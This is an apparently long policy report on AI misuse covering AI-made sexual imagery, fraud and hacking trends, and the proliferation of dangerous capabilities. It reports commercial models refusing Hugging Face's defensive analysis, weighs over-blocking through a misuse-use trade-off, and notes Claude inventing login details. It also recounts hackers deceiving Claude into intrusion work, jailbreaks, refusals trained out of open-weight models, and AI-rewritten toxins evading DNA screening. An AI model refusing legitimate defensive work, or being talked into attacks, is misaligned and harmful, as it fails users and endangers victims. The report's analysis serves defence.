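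Hash matching misses newly generated images because their hashes are not on any list. Suppose offenders circulate 1,000 images, with 100 copies of each. Once analysts have checked the 1,000 originals, software can block all 100,000 copies. If offenders instead generate 100,000 different images, analysts have to check every one to block them all, and by then the offenders can have made more. Platforms can use AI to look for abuse in new images, but it makes mistakes, so people still have to check what it flags.

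Preventing models from making these images is difficult too. Researchers have found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of pictures that developers used to train image models. But Ding and colleagues note that models can produce such images even after developers have filtered the training data, presumably because a model that has learned what children look like and what naked adults look like can combine the two.

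Enforcers can't apply zero tolerance to sexual images of children while tolerating nudify services for adults, because the same tools make both. Some Telegram bots that ISD examined prohibited pictures of minors in their terms, but none appeared to have a way to enforce this. Accounts on X promoted a nudify tool under a picture of a visibly underage girl. A schoolboy who uses one of these tools on a classmate is making an image of child sexual abuse, even if the service advertises to adults.

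A nudify service could estimate the age of the person in each photograph, but it would sometimes mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. A government that wants to allow no AI-made sexual images of children therefore has good reason to ban public nudify services altogether, as Britain and Minnesota have chosen to do.

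## Are AI-assisted fraud and hacking being held in check?

Banks and email providers hold payment-card fraud and spam at a tolerable level, and AI has not clearly changed that. Other kinds of fraud are growing. AI probably contributes, but reported losses were rising fast before criminals had chatbots, and the available figures don't show how much AI has added. Hacking of individuals in England and Wales is less than half as common as in 2017, although it increased in the past year.

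### Six pence in every hundred pounds

Criminals stole about 6p for every £100 spent on British cards in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Total losses were slightly lower than in 2016, even though card spending had grown by about 40%.

| Card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Total losses | £618 million | £595 million |
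| Losses from counterfeit cards | £37 million | £5 million |
| Losses from remote purchases | £432 million | £424 million |
| Cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |

Banks use software to score each payment and block suspicious ones. In 2025 they stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission. According to the consumer group Which?, banks almost always refund the customer when such a payment gets through. They therefore have a financial reason to prevent this fraud.

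Chip cards curbed counterfeiting. Criminals used to copy the data from a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a code copied from one payment won't work for the next. Card networks pushed banks and shops to adopt chips by making whichever side had not upgraded pay for counterfeit fraud. UK Finance credits chips with the long fall in counterfeiting since 2008. Criminals now use counterfeit cards mostly in countries that still lack the technology.

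But a chip doesn't protect a purchase on a website, where a thief only has to type in the card's details. Much of the fraud moved there. Fraud on remote purchases (online, by phone or by post) now accounts for 71% of card losses, while counterfeit cards account for less than 1%. Chips can't explain all of this shift, because online shopping was growing anyway and would have attracted thieves without them.

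Banks responded by sending customers a one-time passcode to confirm a purchase, and criminals now trick people into revealing the codes. The extra step still limits losses. The average loss per case of remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled. The total lost to card fraud has therefore stayed steady, while far more people have to cancel a card.

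In October 2024, Britain extended refunds to scams in which a criminal persuades someone to make a bank transfer. Banks must now refund most victims up to £85,000. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* explains that the sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason not to let criminals open accounts. Victims recovered 88% of eligible losses in the first year. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad, so criminals may start to favour them. Losses on such transfers were already rising in 2024, mostly before the rule took effect.

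### Why spam never had to end

Security firms estimate that spam made up nearly nine in ten emails in the late 2000s and a little under half in recent years. Most people see very little of it. A filter checks whether the sending server has a history of spam, whether it has permission to use the address shown in the email, where the links lead, and whether other users have complained about similar messages.

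Filters limit spam by making it less profitable. In 2008, researchers who infiltrated a spam network found that about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy led to 28 purchases, or one for every 12.5 million messages. If a better filter lets through half as many messages, the spammer has to send twice as many to sell the same amount. Email providers don't expect every spammer to give up, and they could never switch their filters off.

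AI could make each message different and more persuasive. If the new messages sold ten times as well, filters would have to let through only a tenth as many to keep sales the same. Filters could still check the server and the link, which rewording a message doesn't disguise. Filters are much less useful against a scammer who writes to one person at a time from an ordinary account.

### More fraud, and a little of it labelled AI

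Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, about 85% of it from fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) also gives the totals for earlier years, which readers can use to calculate growth rates.

| Year | Reported losses ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2 | |
| 2021 | 6.9 | 64% |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 2023 | 12.5 | 21% |
| 2024 | 16.6 | 33% |
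| 2025 | 20.9 | 26% |

Annual losses had more than doubled in two years by the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They have grown by a smaller percentage every year since, though the largest increase in dollars came in 2025.

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints in 2025. It received 22,364, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Even if AI had caused all of those losses, and none the year before, it would explain only about a fifth of the increase in total reported losses in 2025.

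This count could be too low or too high. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. A victim who never suspects that the voice on the phone was cloned won't mention AI, and the FBI believes many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. But someone who lost his savings in a fake fund that promised to trade with AI might mention it even if the criminals used none.

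The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is mostly because a larger share of them concern investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams alone, the average loss is about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $119,000 for all complaints.

Part of the general rise comes from changes in reporting. Complaints to the FBI rose from 859,532 in 2024 to just over a million in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Among Americans aged 60 and over, complaints of phishing and spoofing (messages that pretend to come from someone else) rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. This 17-fold increase is probably partly due to changes in how people fill in the form or how the FBI sorts the answers. In Britain, the number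 of fraud reports that UK Finance passed to the national reporting service rose by 79% in a year, mainly because UK Finance's members became more engaged, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

The ONS avoids this problem by interviewing a sample of people in England and Wales about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. It estimated 3.4 million frauds in the year to March 2017, 3.2 million in the year to March 2024 and 4.2 million in the following year. Its latest estimate is 4.5 million, for the year to June 2026. So fraud really has become more common, by about 40% in little more than two years. The latest increase came from misuse of bank accounts and cards.

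The amount stolen in Britain has changed much less. UK Finance's members recorded losses of £1.31 billion in 2021 and £1.28 billion in 2025, a larger fall after inflation. Losses from bank-transfer scams grew by 19% in 2025, while losses from other fraud declined.

Impersonation scams are shrinking in Britain, when they should be growing fastest if cloned voices and faked video were driving fraud. Losses to criminals posing as a company's boss fell to £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021, and losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank were the lowest since 2020. Investment, romance and purchase scams all set records, though some of the investment and romance cases began years before anyone reported them.

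Better checks probably explain some of the fall in impersonation scams. British banks now compare the name on an account with the name the customer typed, which helps when a criminal has swapped in his own account details but not when the victim trusts the criminal. Impersonators don't seem to have lost interest, since Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $413 million to people posing as government officials in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024.

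Filings about false identities to Britain's National Fraud Database fell by 35% in the first half of 2026, even though AI should also make it easier to invent a person who can open a bank account. Impersonation of real people increased over the same period (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*, 2026). The fall may mean that banks are catching fewer invented customers. Firms that handle payments made directly from bank accounts told Open Banking (2026) that fraud was becoming more sophisticated but not fundamentally different.

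### What criminals do with chatbots

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for a change in criminals' methods by searching a database of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and read over 3,000 of them closely.

The researchers compared the evidence with two possible futures. In the more dramatic one, a single offender could buy software agents that do the work of a whole gang. In the milder one, which they call "vibercrime", chatbots help people write code and run their schemes, and more beginners join in, but cybercrime otherwise stays much the same.

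So far, AI has changed fraud and hacking even less than the milder scenario suggests. Skilled offenders used it as other programmers do, to check for errors and write routine code. Beginners found it less useful than the ready-made scripts already available on forums, which many had joined as much for company as for knowledge. The clearest gains were in activities that already relied on automation, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

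Hughes and colleagues also think people overstate the importance of chatbots built for crime. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) calls the dark web an important hub for such models, but advertisements are evidence only that people are trying to sell them. On the forums, most users preferred mainstream products. Europol likewise notes that criminals often rely on public models they have "jailbroken", meaning they have found a way around the models' refusals.

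These findings may soon be out of date. When Hughes and colleagues extended their search to July 2026, the total rose from about 98,000 threads over three years to 175,290, an increase of about 77,000 in seven months. The increase doesn't prove that more crimes are succeeding, since legitimate programmers also talked about AI far more over this period.

Another study suggests that AI is more useful for preparing a fraud than for carrying it out. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum modelled on Reddit. It divided fraud into six stages: building technical tools, obtaining stolen data, learning techniques, forging identities, attacking banks and laundering the proceeds. People often discussed AI in the communities focused on learning and preparation, but almost never in those focused on carrying out a fraud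 and collecting the money.

If that reflects actual use, AI is helping with the parts that were already easy to learn. A fraudster who writes better messages still needs a bank account that will accept stolen money. But professional money launderers may not discuss their tools on a forum. Europol describes criminals using AI during live frauds, including in scripts for call-centre staff and in voice chatbots that screen potential victims before a human takes over.

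Sundriyal and colleagues also found that 8.8% of users took part in three or more stages and wrote 48.4% of everything posted. If these people connect otherwise separate specialists, police could disrupt more by pursuing them than by arresting users at random. But they may be easier to replace than their number of posts suggests.

### Banning the users

AI companies have some control over criminals because criminals prefer mainstream models. A company can run classifiers, which are smaller models that flag suspicious requests, and have investigators look for accounts that seem to belong to the same person. It can then close the accounts, warn the victims and send other companies the email addresses, domains or malicious files it has linked to the offender. A company can't do any of this when the offender runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

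In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had told the model that they were doing legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. The company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

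This is a more serious use of AI than any Hughes and colleagues describe, but their study deliberately excluded state hackers and organised crime groups. A few well-funded teams can make rapid progress even when forums show little sign of it.

In early 2025 Microsoft also disclosed a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services, bypassed the safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and the company later named four of the people it accused. Banning the accounts would have been little use, because they belonged to innocent customers.

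Bans also depend on how well companies check new accounts. Many services ask for a phone number, but criminals can rent those in bulk. Europol describes a network in Latvia that ran 40,000 SIM cards and helped customers create more than 49 million online accounts before police arrested seven people in October 2025. Banned fraudsters can probably use such suppliers to return the same day, and they can also switch to another company's model.

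Company reports can't show how common AI-assisted fraud and hacking are. A company can report only the offenders it catches, and it can't see what they do on a competitor's service after it closes their accounts. A ban may still be worthwhile if it interrupts an attack or gives victims time to change their passwords. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that models' safeguards are limiting new forms of harm. They also point to competition between offenders, who run short of customers and usable accounts as more of them try the same scheme.

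### Scam compounds move

Forum users are also a poor guide to the largest frauds. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. The FBI says organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using forced labour by victims of human trafficking. A worker befriends a target by message and leads them to a fake investment platform that displays invented profits. When the target tries to withdraw money, the scammers ask for taxes and fees.

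Many of these workers live in guarded compounds near borders. In October 2025, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled across the river to Thailand. A raid can free workers, but the owners can start again wherever officials will protect them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime had warned that April that crackdowns were pushing operators into more remote parts of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, and that the groups were also expanding into Africa, South America and the Pacific. Like the cocaine trade before it, the business is profitable and easy to move to places with weak governments.

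AI could make the compounds easier to move. They are easy to spot partly because they house so many people to write messages. If chatbots did most of the writing, a gang could work from a few rented flats, and police would get less evidence from satellite pictures and escaped workers. The gang might also traffic fewer people, which would be a gain even if it stole as much money as before.

Raids have not visibly reduced losses in the United States, where reported losses to these scams rose by 25% in 2025 and complaints by 48%. Through Operation Level Up, the FBI also tries to reach people while they are still paying. It estimates that the operation has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, equal to about 7% of losses to these scams in 2025 alone.

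Advertising may be a better place to intervene, because a gang that moves its compound still has to find victims. Two-thirds of British bank-transfer scams begin online. In a trial, UK Finance shared intelligence with a major platform, and detection of fraudulent advertisements improved by 30%. Europol points out that a bank can lose its licence for facilitating financial crime, while the big platforms face no comparable penalty for fraudulent advertisements.

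### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders against hacking can use the same AI skills as attackers. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal break in or help the program's owner repair it. The owner has the advantage of seeing the program first, and one repair can protect every copy.

In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software without human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what AI can do now.

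Repair lagged behind discovery even in the contest, and the gap is likely to be wider outside it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's software and have to check that each proposed repair doesn't break something else. If AI reports 100 flaws a month to a project that can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month. Until users install a repaired version, an attacker can compare it with the old one to find the flaw, and AI speeds up that work too, so a hospital that takes six months to update its equipment may be in more danger after the repair is released than before.

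National crime figures don't yet show attackers gaining a large advantage over defenders. The ONS estimates that people in England and Wales experienced 817,000 incidents of computer misuse, mainly hacking and viruses, in the year to June 2026. That is 23% more than a year earlier but 54% fewer than in the year to March 2017. In the latest annual survey of British businesses, about one in five reported being the victim of a cybercrime, much the same as in the previous survey.

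These figures count incidents or victims, not damage, so they could stay flat while a few attacks became far more destructive. The recent rise among individuals came from unauthorised access to personal information, which increased by 29% to 689,000 incidents. Fixing software flaws faster wouldn't necessarily reverse that rise, because criminals can also get in by tricking someone into giving up a password.

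## Can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from spreading?

Some researchers want to keep terrorists from ever getting AI capabilities that would help them kill thousands of people, because such an attack can't be reversed the way a bank refunds card fraud. Governments and companies can delay the spread of these capabilities, but they probably can't stop it. The best open-weight models now trail the best public models by roughly three to seven months.

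### The case for denying access

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states should guard advanced AI as they guard the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They reason that states can deter one another with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so it is safer to limit what terrorists can do.

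In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000 despite its limited expertise. A similar group with detailed help from an AI model might make a pathogen instead. Because a pathogen spreads by itself, even a small release could cause a pandemic.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that giving defenders the same AI would not cancel out this danger, because attackers have the advantage. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus. Power grids and water plants often run outdated software for years, partly because their operators can't shut them down to update it. Where a technology favours defenders, Hendrycks and colleagues would let it spread widely.

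They propose restrictions at three points:

- Sellers of high-end AI chips would need licences, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer had declared. A chip could also work out roughly where it was from signal delays, and switch itself off if someone had smuggled it into the wrong country.
- Developers would protect their models' weights (the trained parameters) well enough to stop terrorists and rogue employees. Stopping a superpower's spies seems implausible to Hendrycks and colleagues. States could also agree not to allow the release of weights for any model as capable as an expert virologist.
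- Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help. Governments would test these safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

No single restriction has to be perfect, since an attacker would have to get past several.

### Why a fixed level of capability is hard to contain

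In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of this argument. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she thinks a lasting policy of denying access to dangerous capabilities would be ineffective and would threaten freedom.

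Her reason is that a policy can have two kinds of target. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. Training these takes enormous computing clusters that few organisations can build, so governments can keep track of them. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but once a developer has reached a given level, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A policy against terrorism has the second kind of target, because a terrorist only needs a model good enough for the attack.

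Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on more and more people and still miss more bombs. Similarly, export controls might limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement.

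Toner would therefore use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it. She calls the period between a capability appearing in the leading models and appearing in widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do. They could help hospitals and utilities secure their systems, build the newest models into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment, and invest in treatments that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

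Defenders can also start before the buffer opens if someone forecasts the capability:

preparation time = warning before the capability appears + buffer

Suppose evaluators predict a dangerous capability eight months before a leading model has it, and open-weight models match that model four months after it appears. Defenders then have 12 months to prepare. If they need 18, the public is exposed for six months. Delaying the open-weight models by six months or predicting the capability six months earlier would close the gap.

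Toner values the current practice, in which developers keep new models private and open equivalents follow months or years later, because it gives society time to build defences. But she concedes that this buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build. A new technique could suddenly make models already on people's computers much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she would not "particularly like our chances".

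The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Toner takes Hendrycks and colleagues to want denial indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it buys time to make society more resilient. She also finds that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two. The two sides still disagree about where to put the effort. A government that expects denial to hold has a reason to keep tightening it as models get cheaper, while one that expects a few months' delay has to use that time to make hospitals and water plants more resilient.

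### What falling prices measure

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), working for the research group Epoch AI, measured how quickly the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a model that got 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a model could do as well for 0.04 cents a question.

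On average, the cost fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and $455 after three. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, so the same work would cost $1,000 to $8,000 after three years. At either rate, an individual could soon afford it.

The price of a given score falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye found that it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The steepest fall therefore comes when defenders have had the least time to prepare. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, so part of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins.

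All these figures are for running a model, which is much cheaper than training one. A terrorist group could still be unable to afford to train its own model, even after the price of each answer had fallen sharply. But if another organisation publishes the weights, the group doesn't have to pay for training.

The figures also don't measure the cost of an attack. Suppose a biological attack would cost a group $500,000, including $1,000 for AI advice. If the price of that advice fell 13-fold, the group would save $923, less than 0.2% of the total. The group would still need a laboratory, materials and people with practical skill. AI would increase the danger mainly by helping people succeed where they would otherwise have failed, and a benchmark score is weak evidence of that.

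The price of AI matters more in hacking, where a model can do most of the work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. If that cost also fell 13-fold in a year, the same attack would then cost about $77.

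### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on 3 December 2026. It measures the lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. The open-weight leader, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

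Other general estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The lag in hacking seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) of GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

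AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap appeared to be closing. But in October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two methods are too different to establish a trend. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so these results can't be used to estimate how far open-weight models trail in biology.

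The lag is only a rough guide to the length of the buffer. Raschka compares public models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. That would give extra time to the few people who knew about those models, but not to a hospital that didn't. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) also distinguishes the gap in release dates from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute. A skilled attacker might steal access to a closed model, or get around its safeguards, long before an open equivalent exists.

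Other attackers may have to wait longer, since the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people own. Someone who rents servers to run one leaves a trail that a hosting company or the police might notice. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. People can then use the capability at home, where nobody else can observe it.

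### Today's restrictions

Developers already use refusal training and classifiers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. These safeguards have become much harder to get around. Hendrycks and colleagues mention systems that resisted tens of thousands of attempts before anyone succeeded. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that adding classifiers to a Claude model cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. This is good evidence that the classifiers block most attempts, but it can't show how many biological attacks they have prevented, because nobody knows how many people would have tried to carry one out.

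Such safeguards stop working once a model's weights are released, because users can run the model without the classifiers and train the refusals away. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly modified to lack safeguards. Casper estimates that leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. That should stop a casual user, but a determined one who has the missing material could probably train the model on it.

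Developers can also limit who gets a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them find and fix flaws in important software. AISI found that this model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. A limited release uses the adaptation buffer much as Toner recommends. It has clearly given some defenders a head start, but no comparison shows how many break-ins it prevented.

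The head start ends when an open-weight model catches up. If the lag of four to seven months held for Mythos Preview, equivalent models would have appeared between August and November. Governments have so far done little to lengthen the lag. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for hacking risk, but the framework reportedly excludes open models. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

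Synthetic DNA screening applies at a different point, when a customer orders DNA from a company that makes it, as many laboratories do. A company that screens compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. Synthetic DNA is a chokepoint, like the precursors used to make methamphetamine, because someone who got dangerous advice from any model would still need the physical material. Screening therefore remains useful after a model's weights have spread.

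But screening works only if nearly every supplier does it well. In 2024, a team led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which it had ordered to test their checks. US rules under President Biden required scientists with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screened, but did not bind customers who paid privately.

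AI can also make screening harder. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software missed many of the rewritten versions. The researchers and suppliers used the time before publication to update the software, which then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers will need to keep updating it as design tools improve.

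### When a safeguard stops the wrong person

Restrictions on AI also block people with good reasons to use it. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the misuse-use trade-off. A restriction can easily prevent more legitimate use than misuse, because the same knowledge serves both and most people who want it are harmless.

Suppose a model receives 10 million questions about viruses, 100 of them from people planning an attack. A filter blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless for each dangerous one. Few people would accept that ratio to prevent a phishing email, but most would probably accept it to prevent a pandemic, although some of the blocked questions might have come from scientists working on a vaccine.

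Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting a capability is justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and there is a way to target the misuse. Biological weapons easily meet the first condition. Fraud usually doesn't meet the second, because banks and email filters can stop much of it even if the model is unrestricted.

Better-targeted restrictions place less of a burden on legitimate users. Hendrycks and colleagues would let virologists ask questions that are blocked for anonymous accounts, if the virologists first prove their identity and their need. This helps a scientist at a well-known university more than an independent researcher, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

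Restrictions can also hurt defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that when Hugging Face was investigating an attack on its own systems, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' files. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped this attack can stop millions more. Attackers can use a stolen account or a modified model, while a company that obeys the law may have to wait for permission. The incident shows that a restriction can delay defenders, but one incident can't show that open-weight models help defenders more than attackers overall.

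### Defences slower than the buffer

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for putting less effort into restricting models and more into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. A model that helps to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish advertising from phishing. An email filter that checks the sender and the links has a better chance of detecting phishing. They also worry that restricting powerful AI to a few actors creates single points of failure. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central.

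The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as measures that act before, during and after a shock. DNA screening, for example, makes a biological attack less likely, and stockpiled masks let hospitals keep working during one. Afterwards, a country can rebuild its health service so that the next outbreak does less damage. Most of these measures also help against natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

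Speed is the main weakness of this approach. Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, which should limit how quickly AI transforms society. But the organisations that have to build the defences are slow too. The Next Web cites Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, who points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If the hospital needs two years to replace its equipment and the buffer lasts six months, it will be exposed for 18 months.

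Even quick defences can be too slow. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Chrome browser as software that is safer because it updates often. Yet GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, which also updates often, in the short interval between when a fix was published and when users received it. Firefox's developers could shorten that interval or keep fixes private until users have them, but the operators of an old water plant have no such easy remedy.

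Defenders can start some of the slow work before a particular AI capability appears. Protective equipment works against pathogens that nobody has designed yet, and up-to-date software also makes a hospital safer from human hackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that societies have a narrow window to prepare while the threats from open-weight models are still comparatively limited, and that they should keep regulating AI in the meantime. This preparation is hard to fund because a health minister who stockpiles masks will have to defend the cost every year without an outbreak.

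Delay is most valuable when defences can't be ready in time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would judge each open release partly by how much harm society could absorb at the time, so a model that is too dangerous to release now could become acceptable later. For example, a developer could hold back a model that was very good at attacking hospital equipment until most hospitals had replaced the vulnerable equipment. But the delay would last only if other developers waited too, including the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open-weight models.

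## Which AI misuse harms can be held at a tolerable level?

Most fraud and most hacking of ordinary firms can be held at a tolerable level, because victims can usually recover and defenders see enough cases to learn from. No number of successful biological attacks is tolerable, since a single one could kill more people than all other AI misuse combined. Sexual images are harder to classify because, although police may be able to hold their number down, few of the women and children in them would consider the remaining number tolerable.

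### How a safety regulator draws the line

Industrial safety regulators have had to quantify how much danger people may face. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained its method in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which divides risks into three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity changes or stops, whatever its benefits, except in rare cases |
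| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in 1 million | Whoever creates the risk reduces it as far as reasonably practicable and reviews it regularly |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Usually nothing more |

Few industries come near the upper limits. In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and 1 in 21,400 in construction. The limits therefore constrain companies less often than the rule for the middle band, which requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

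Suppose a safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a death at a factory by 1 in 1,000. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so the safeguard is worth about £1,000 a year. The factory should buy it only if it costs less than that under Becker's rule, but under HSE's rule it may have to buy it even at £2,000 a year, though probably not at £100,000.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risks there just tolerable after improvements. The limit therefore reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns against applying it directly to very different dangers.

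HSE also lets public concern override its numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government required providers of certain adventure activities to get a licence, even though few people had died in such activities.

People tolerate industrial risks because they want jobs and electricity. Only the criminal benefits from a fraud, but people benefit from fast payments and capable AI models, and they may accept some misuse to keep them. A nudify service has hardly any benefit to weigh against its harm, so a government can ban the whole business and still expect some people to break the law.

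### Borrowing the method for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also declared their intention to set thresholds for such risks (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do without further safeguards, such as helping a novice make a weapon. A risk threshold directly limits the risk itself. For example, it might limit how much a model can increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Risk thresholds are closer to HSE's approach, in which a company must also keep reducing a risk that is already below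 the upper limit.

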